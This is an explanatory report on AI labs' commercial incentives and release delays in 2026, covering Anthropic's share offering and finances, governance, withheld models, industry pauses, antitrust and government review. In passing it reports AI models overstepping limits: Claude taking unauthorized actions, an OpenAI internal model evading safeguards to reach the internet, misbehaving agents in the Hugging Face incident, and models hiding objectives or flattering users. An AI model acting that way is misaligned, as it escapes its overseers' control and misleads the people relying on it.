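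Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court isn't known to have ruled. His chances look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if he won, the appeals court would probably consider only the time limit, leaving another court to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

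The judge had also set aside a second group of claims that this jury did not consider, including antitrust and false advertising claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition. Rulings on these claims would not settle what obligations OpenAI has to its founding purpose. State attorneys general can sue to enforce a charity's purpose even if a donor has missed the deadline to sue, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already negotiated the 2025 recapitalization with OpenAI and let it go ahead.

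## Autumn 2026: Anthropic's share offering and its fixed computing bills

OpenAI remained privately held after its 2025 recapitalization. Anthropic went public a year later, which required it to publish detailed accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. It published the S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and 10. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19.

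Although the third-quarter figures are unaudited, the accounts are strong evidence about Anthropic's incentives, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. The risk warnings are weaker evidence. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a problem the company warned them about.

### Revenue and the $80 billion loss

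Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of about $80 billion, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Nearly all the rest came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more, and the company records the increase as a loss. If a lender puts in $1 billion and the shares it can claim become worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss without paying anyone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the notes have in effect already become shares.

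*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, which excludes that charge and several others, including staff pay in shares. Pay in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, so the adjusted figure is flattering. The cash figures are harder to dispute, with operations bringing in $3.93 billion and only $482 million spent on equipment and other long-lived assets.

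The S-1 gave results up to June, and the first amendment added the third quarter. The table combines figures from Tully, Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. The first-quarter figures are the totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026, billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
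|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. That ratio tripled by the spring. It then fell, mainly because Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. The third-quarter loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

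Competition also affected Anthropic's income. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Still, Anthropic was in a much stronger position than OpenAI had been in 2025, when GPT-5 probably failed to earn back its cost. At least in the first half of 2026, Anthropic didn't need to rush out a model to pay its bills.

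### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's future computing bills are much larger. Published totals for its compute commitments range from $630 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases, added up by Tully |
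| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rough total from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same total in the November 10 amendment |

The last two totals are the most complete, though they include a little non-compute spending. New or enlarged deals explain part of the increase. For example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two filings. Nobody has published a contract-by-contract reconciliation with the $630 billion.

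Some of these payments are more certain than others. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the seven contracts by value, or $441 billion, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Yicai article reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for deals that either side might still end or that depend on conditions, such as a partner finding finance or finishing a data center. The $895.4 billion total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

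The timing of the payments matters more to a decision about a release date than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The first year's bill averages $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The average rises to about $9.8 billion a month from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

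Anthropic has a reason to sign such contracts, since it learned in the third quarter how expensive it is to buy compute late. Amodei said in December 2025 that, to avoid ordering more than it can pay for, Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, a level it thinks it has about a 90% chance of exceeding. This rule is cautious, but how well it protects Anthropic depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

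### How a delay becomes a cash shortfall

Suppose a lab owes $5.9 billion a month for compute and spends $1.5 billion a month on everything else. Its current models bring in $7 billion a month, and a new model would raise this to $8.5 billion. The table shows the lab's monthly finances in billions of dollars. In the last column, the lab can cancel $1 billion of compute that it had reserved for the new model's customers.

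| | New model on sale | Delay, fixed bill | Delay, partly cancellable bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Compute | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Other costs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cash left over | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

A three-month delay turns an expected surplus of $3.3 billion into a shortfall of $1.2 billion if the computing bill is fixed, but still leaves a surplus of $1.8 billion if the lab can cancel part of the bill. The idle compute isn't entirely wasted, because the lab can use it for research or for the safety tests that caused the delay.

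A lab with no savings would have to borrow the $1.2 billion or release the model. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised another $81 billion in November. The total, about $228 billion before fees, would cover the shortfall in the example about 190 times.

In a much harsher case, Anthropic's revenue would never rise above its third-quarter level, it would pay its commitments on schedule, and its other cash costs would stay near $1.5 billion a month, roughly what its adjusted third-quarter results imply. It would then spend about $1.8 billion a month more than it took in during the first year, and about $5.6 billion a month more after that. Its reserves would last until late 2030. They would run out sooner if lenders withdrew the credit or if Anthropic had to pay for compute outside the stated total, and later if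 some of the conditional deals fell through.

So delaying a release by a few weeks or months can't plausibly endanger Anthropic's solvency at present. The commitments create longer-term pressure, because Anthropic has to keep growing for years to use the computing capacity it has ordered, and it would still owe most of the money if it stopped competing at the frontier.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

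Anthropic devoted about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete, may be outdated", and that people have already bypassed them.

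*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also covers less routine warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". These warnings are more informative than a general warning about catastrophe because they describe a specific way faster research could weaken safety checks.

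Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Investors could therefore lose everything. Askell and her co-authors expected liability law to give companies too little reason for caution when the potential harm is that large.

In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research. Eight days later, it said it had. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If his reading is right, Anthropic's investors are paying for a development that its safety policy is supposed to control as a danger.

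Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators into the company without waiting for other companies to do the same, but it wants the rest of its slowdown proposals to apply to the whole industry. He accepts that Anthropic doesn't fully maximize profits, but thinks it played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

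Anthropic's next move supports part of that complaint. On November 30, five weeks after filing, it delayed training its next model without waiting for its competitors. The filing seems to have understated what the company would do alone, at least for a delay of six weeks. A company has some reason to write a prospectus that way. It can still take precautions it didn't promise, but if it promises expensive ones, investors might pay less for its shares and could sue if it doesn't deliver them.

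### Three protections from shareholders

Anthropic calls its governance "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Ordinary shareholders get one vote per share but can't control the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. If the directors delay a model and profits fall, they can cite that purpose in their defense, but they could also cite it to defend a release by pointing to the model's benefits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors weigh the stated purpose, so people harmed by a hasty release can't bring such a suit.

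The second protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It could therefore replace directors who put earnings ahead of safety, and no investor could outvote it on those seats, but it generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance with no special focus on AI safety. However, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise it wants trustees to have.

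The third protection is the founders' voting majority. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Even if every other shareholder demanded an earlier release, they would lose the vote. This protects safety only as far as the founders want it to. They also own ordinary shares, so they gain from a higher price, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely. If enough of them leave, the trust takes over.

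These arrangements limit investors' voting power, but Microsoft influenced the outcome of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 without having a vote. Anthropic's business partners hold mostly non-voting shares, and some of them, such as Google and Amazon, also supply its compute. SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, is another supplier. Supply contracts may protect Anthropic from sudden threats, but it will need more capacity and has to stay on good terms with companies that can provide it. *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of their holdings would still be tied to the share price, so they would also have an interest in keeping it high.

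### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, the largest offering until Anthropic's. Its rocket and satellite internet businesses can help cover xAI's losses, and a late model affects its share price less than it would Anthropic's. This gives xAI some financial room to be careful, but it also meant that xAI's own accounts received even less public scrutiny. Google DeepMind has long been in a similar position inside Alphabet, and Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

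Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to list in 2026, partly because the first to list might have an advantage with investors. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. According to market reports cited in the Yicai article, OpenAI meanwhile cut its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

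OpenAI faces pressure from investors even as a private company. In 2022, its executives pursued a revenue target because they believed Microsoft needed to see it before investing more. A private company that needs money soon may be under more pressure than a public one with more than $200 billion available. The race to list first also gave both labs a reason to look strong at a particular moment. A new model can help with that, but none of these reports shows that either lab released one early for that reason.

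### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic initially offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold about 980 million at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion as trading began, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), less than the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion investors had expected in October.

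| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and closed at just over $97 |
| November 24 | Fell to about $76, below the offer price |
| November 30 | Rose about 7% at the opening, after the announcement of the training delay |

The cause of the fall on November 24 was unclear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). One analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokerages remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Investors in the wider market were already worried about AI on the day of the listing, when American share indexes closed at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

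### Whether the stock market will make Anthropic hurry

Quarterly results are one reason to expect pressure to release models quickly. Public investors usually want steady growth and wider margins, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. Delaying a model from March to April would push its early revenue into the next quarter's results. Shareholders who can't vote out the directors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. These effects would matter more to Anthropic as its compute bills grow.

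However, the founders' votes and the trust's board majority mean that nobody can remove Anthropic's leaders for missing a quarterly forecast, and the company doesn't need to raise money soon. This makes it doubtful that shareholders could force a release, but the share price may still influence executives, who own shares and must keep employees who do.

The training delay was the first test, and it came eleven days after the listing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) called it Anthropic's first major public decision about a model's release since then. It is some evidence that a newly public company can put off a model, and the 7% rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster. But the price had fallen sharply the week before, and Amodei published his proposals for regulating the whole industry in the same essay, so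 investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the decision. A harder test would be a long delay to a finished model just before weak results, and Anthropic hasn't yet reported a quarter as a public company.

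Most of the criticism around the listing was about AI safety. On November 19, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Speakers included Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over AI safety. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry toward self-improving AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren instead wrote to Amodei in October that the offering could bring risk into the financial system.

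Nolan doesn't report that Coxon or the others left because of the share sale, so their departures are evidence of disagreement over Anthropic's research but only weak evidence of pressure from shareholders. The listing could even make it easier for employees to object. At OpenAI, departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong ban on criticism risked losing shares they couldn't readily sell. Anthropic employees who can sell their shares on the open market have less to fear from leaving, although those who still hold most of their shares will lose money if public criticism lowers the price.

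## 2019–2026: When companies have held models back

In 2019, OpenAI first withheld a model because of its possible dangers, and other AI companies have since done the same when they had much more to lose. These cases are evidence against the idea that labs always release a model as soon as they can, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each company gave up.

### GPT-2 in four stages

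In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It initially published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

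Meanwhile, other people rebuilt the model, including two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling, who did so in August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full version, and it had found no malicious use of the smaller versions already available. By the time it released the full version in November, other developers had published bigger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

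The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, because it had no product to sell in 2019. The decision annoyed many researchers, but the warning probably brought GPT-2 more attention than an ordinary release would have. The case is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves under commercial pressure. It also shows that withholding a model works only until others can build or steal it. In 2022, Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access.

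### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the month it put Claude on sale, the company said it had held the model back because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that the gap between Claude and the best public models had since narrowed.

That year of waiting may have hurt Anthropic commercially. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and won a lead among chatbots that lasted for years. Anthropic might not have won the same users, since it was a small company and even OpenAI could barely serve the demand. But it gave up the chance to try, although no rule required it to wait.

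OpenAI reportedly heard rumors that autumn of the chatbot Anthropic was holding back, and it apparently rushed out ChatGPT partly because it feared a rival launch. A company that quietly holds back a model can still put pressure on competitors, who have to guess when the model will come out.

Amodei points to choices like this as proof of Anthropic's priorities. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

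### Mythos and models for internal use

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold widely, to a small number of vetted organizations because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. The restriction was still in place in June, according to TechCentral.ie. By November Anthropic was offering two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

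Anthropic hasn't published how much the restriction cost. It lost sales to everyone outside the vetted group, but a lab short of compute loses less by turning customers away, and Anthropic was soon renting extra capacity at high prices. The restriction also had some value as advertising, since even the White House acknowledged how powerful the model was.

In August Anthropic described "Model 2", which it said it had no plans to offer outside the company. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release, so keeping Model 2 internal isn't evidence of restraint. A lab can use an internal model to speed up its own research without giving rivals a chance to copy it.

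Models used only internally can also be dangerous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) noted that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and sell only products built on them, such as tools for science or office work. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

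These fears come from unnamed people and concern decisions the companies haven't yet made. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For that reason, a count of withheld models is a poor measure of caution.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

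The Chinese lab Moonshot chose to weaken a model rather than delay it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. It reported 33% for the model's predecessor.

Moonshot made the model's weights public on November 4. A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove safeguards added after training, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few precautions that might last. It made the model slightly worse than it could have been for customers who want to attack computers or test their own defenses. But the new version was still far better at hacking than the old one, and Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The company may have gained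 some trust abroad, though there is no direct evidence that the change won it customers.

### Whether safety pays

If customers, courts and insurers reward careful companies, restraint can be profitable. Business customers are likely to care most, because a model's mistakes cost them money directly. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored highest in the 2025 transparency index. Anthropic, known for its attention to safety, increased its revenue about 14-fold in a year. But its models were also among the most capable, so its growth can't show how much customers were paying for caution.

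Sales after a company becomes less careful are a better test of whether customers reward safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Buyers either didn't know, didn't mind or cared more about how good the models were. Customers can only reward safety that they notice, and they can also prefer a faulty model, as OpenAI's trial users did in April 2025 with the flattering version of GPT-4o that the company soon had to withdraw.

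Consumers sometimes reward a company for taking a principled stand. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store shortly after Anthropic rejected demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which credits Axios. However, the app is free to download, and the dispute was about a government customer's demands, not how long Anthropic tests its models.

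The effect on recruitment may be stronger. Amodei claims that rivals respond "almost without fail" when recruits credit a safety practice for their choice of Anthropic, but that customers only "sometimes" have a similar effect. Mowshowitz suspects that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead other employers about what matters to recruits.

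Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm their customers never see. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Insurance could turn that distant risk into a yearly premium that is lower for careful labs, but the savings would usually be too small to pay for a delay. Suppose an extra month of testing reduces the chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%. An insurer that passed on the whole benefit would cut the premium by $10 million, while the delay would cost the hypothetical lab described earlier $600 million. The potential claim would have to be $60 billion for the savings to match that cost. Insurers may be unable to cover losses much larger than that, as Anthropic warned its investors.

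Safety work is therefore most profitable when it addresses faults that are common and easy to notice. Companies mostly withheld models over rarer and more serious dangers, so their decisions are harder to explain by customer demand alone.

### From the employees' letter to a joint call

By the summer of 2026, labs were calling for restraint across the industry. On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI that designs its own successors, and called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for its share offering only days before. Warning that a technology is dangerously powerful can impress investors, but asking for limits on it is unlikely to convince them that the company will grow.

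In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had reportedly cast the deciding vote for ChatGPT's early release in 2022.

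Two labs then paused some of their work:

- OpenAI paused some model development in August over the cybersecurity risks of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own precautions were good enough for it not to slow down.
- Anthropic disclosed on September 1 that it had in fact paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

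Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for the pauses, according to Fortune (2026), but the labs attributed them to the incidents and test results. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but wanted the next pause to come before any "absurd loss of control events". OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Labs evidently will accept delays once a danger is hard to ignore, but the letter's signatories had a higher standard in mind.

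On September 12 Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing power. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

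He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all backed the call by that evening, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train their models on and would probably sell fewer in a slowdown. The labs risked little by endorsing the call, since the limits would bind them only if their rivals accepted the same limits.

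### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

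If the release also slips by six weeks, the delay would cost a lab like the hypothetical one about $830 million. The actual cost to Anthropic is unknown. Nolan reported that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The timing suited Anthropic because it had new models to sell, having released them three weeks earlier.

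A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a sacrifice, since a lab that has just finished pretraining may want its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Moving so many staff is harder to explain as a normal part of the training cycle. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle the question.

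Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They used a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. The model produced a wide range of outcomes.

The result is so small because the group assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. In a simplified calculation, which is not the group's own, a model that would have made research 6% faster is held back for six weeks. Researchers lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 days × 0.06), but they keep improving methods that will also make the delayed model better. If all research stopped as well, the loss would be close to the full six weeks.

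Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. His group, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a far larger slowdown and has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The group therefore has a reason to emphasize how little Anthropic is doing, but it treated Anthropic's other experiment more favorably. In that experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he wants a law that starts with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

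The first two columns below give Lifland's medians. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
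| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. If six generations of models each waited 14 days and all research stopped during those waits, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock put the total delay at less than half of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

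Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed waiting periods would add a few months at most. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

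The estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be more valuable than an estimate of two or three days suggests. Lifland also sees value in practicing a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and the next model should be better when it arrives. That is why the delay does little to postpone danger, but it also makes the delay less of a sacrifice for Anthropic.

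### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, although each may slow down on its own. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for slower development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

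The allegation is unproven, and public support for the same idea from several executives doesn't by itself establish an agreement. But the economic concern behind it is reasonable. The model in the earlier example cost $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month in gross profit. If rivals overtake it after four months, its developer loses $1 billion. If all the labs slow down and the model leads for eight months, its developer makes $1 billion. Meanwhile, customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the ones they have. The labs' motives are hard to judge because a joint slowdown could make the world safer and also make them richer.

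Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or accident reports. An agreement on how fast to develop models is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, so companies would face less legal risk if a law set the limit.

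Asking for such a law raises a different suspicion, that a company wants regulation for its own benefit. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Established labs can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new competitors can, and a speed limit tends to preserve existing leads. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

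Other parts of his plan would constrain Anthropic by letting the government block its models, giving outsiders access to its work and leaving states free to pass stricter laws. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would have little reason to ask for more liability and more regulators. The charge that Anthropic is seeking such protection is strongest against the speed limit and weakest against the outside testing.

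### Chinese competitors

American officials and technology executives have repeatedly objected that a slowdown would give China a decisive advantage. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long could use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too or American policy held them back. He wants to keep controls on chip exports and seek agreement with China on safety. He welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

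Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how much depends on such an agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees who commented on the July letter, also wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

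Competition with China is a weaker argument against a short delay. Six weeks is a small part of even a six-month lead, and improving security during the delay could stop a competitor from stealing the model. So competition with China doesn't explain why a lab would refuse a few more weeks of testing, though competition with an American rival only weeks behind might.

### Government control over release dates

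The US government has already delayed releases without any agreement among the labs. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order giving the government up to 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release. The review is officially voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events in June made the government's review process look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it couldn't offer again until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. By early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how the reviews work.

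Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after the withdrawal. It might have grown faster otherwise, but losing its best models for almost three weeks evidently didn't cause lasting commercial damage. This fits the earlier estimate that delaying GPT-5 by a few weeks would have cost OpenAI relatively little.

A review that applies to every lab also costs each lab less than delaying a release alone. If two rivals both wait 30 days, neither gains the other's customers, and most of the income they miss comes in later. This holds only if the government treats them alike. In June it removed one company's models from sale first, which gave competitors a chance to win that company's customers. Secret criteria make unequal treatment harder to detect, and they prevent labs from learning which precautions would get a model approved sooner.

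The review is also limited to customer releases, so it does not cover a model like Model 2 that a lab uses only internally. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block risky training and internal use as well. Lifland's group expects many of the government's judgments to be disputed, but it supports this power because it trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.
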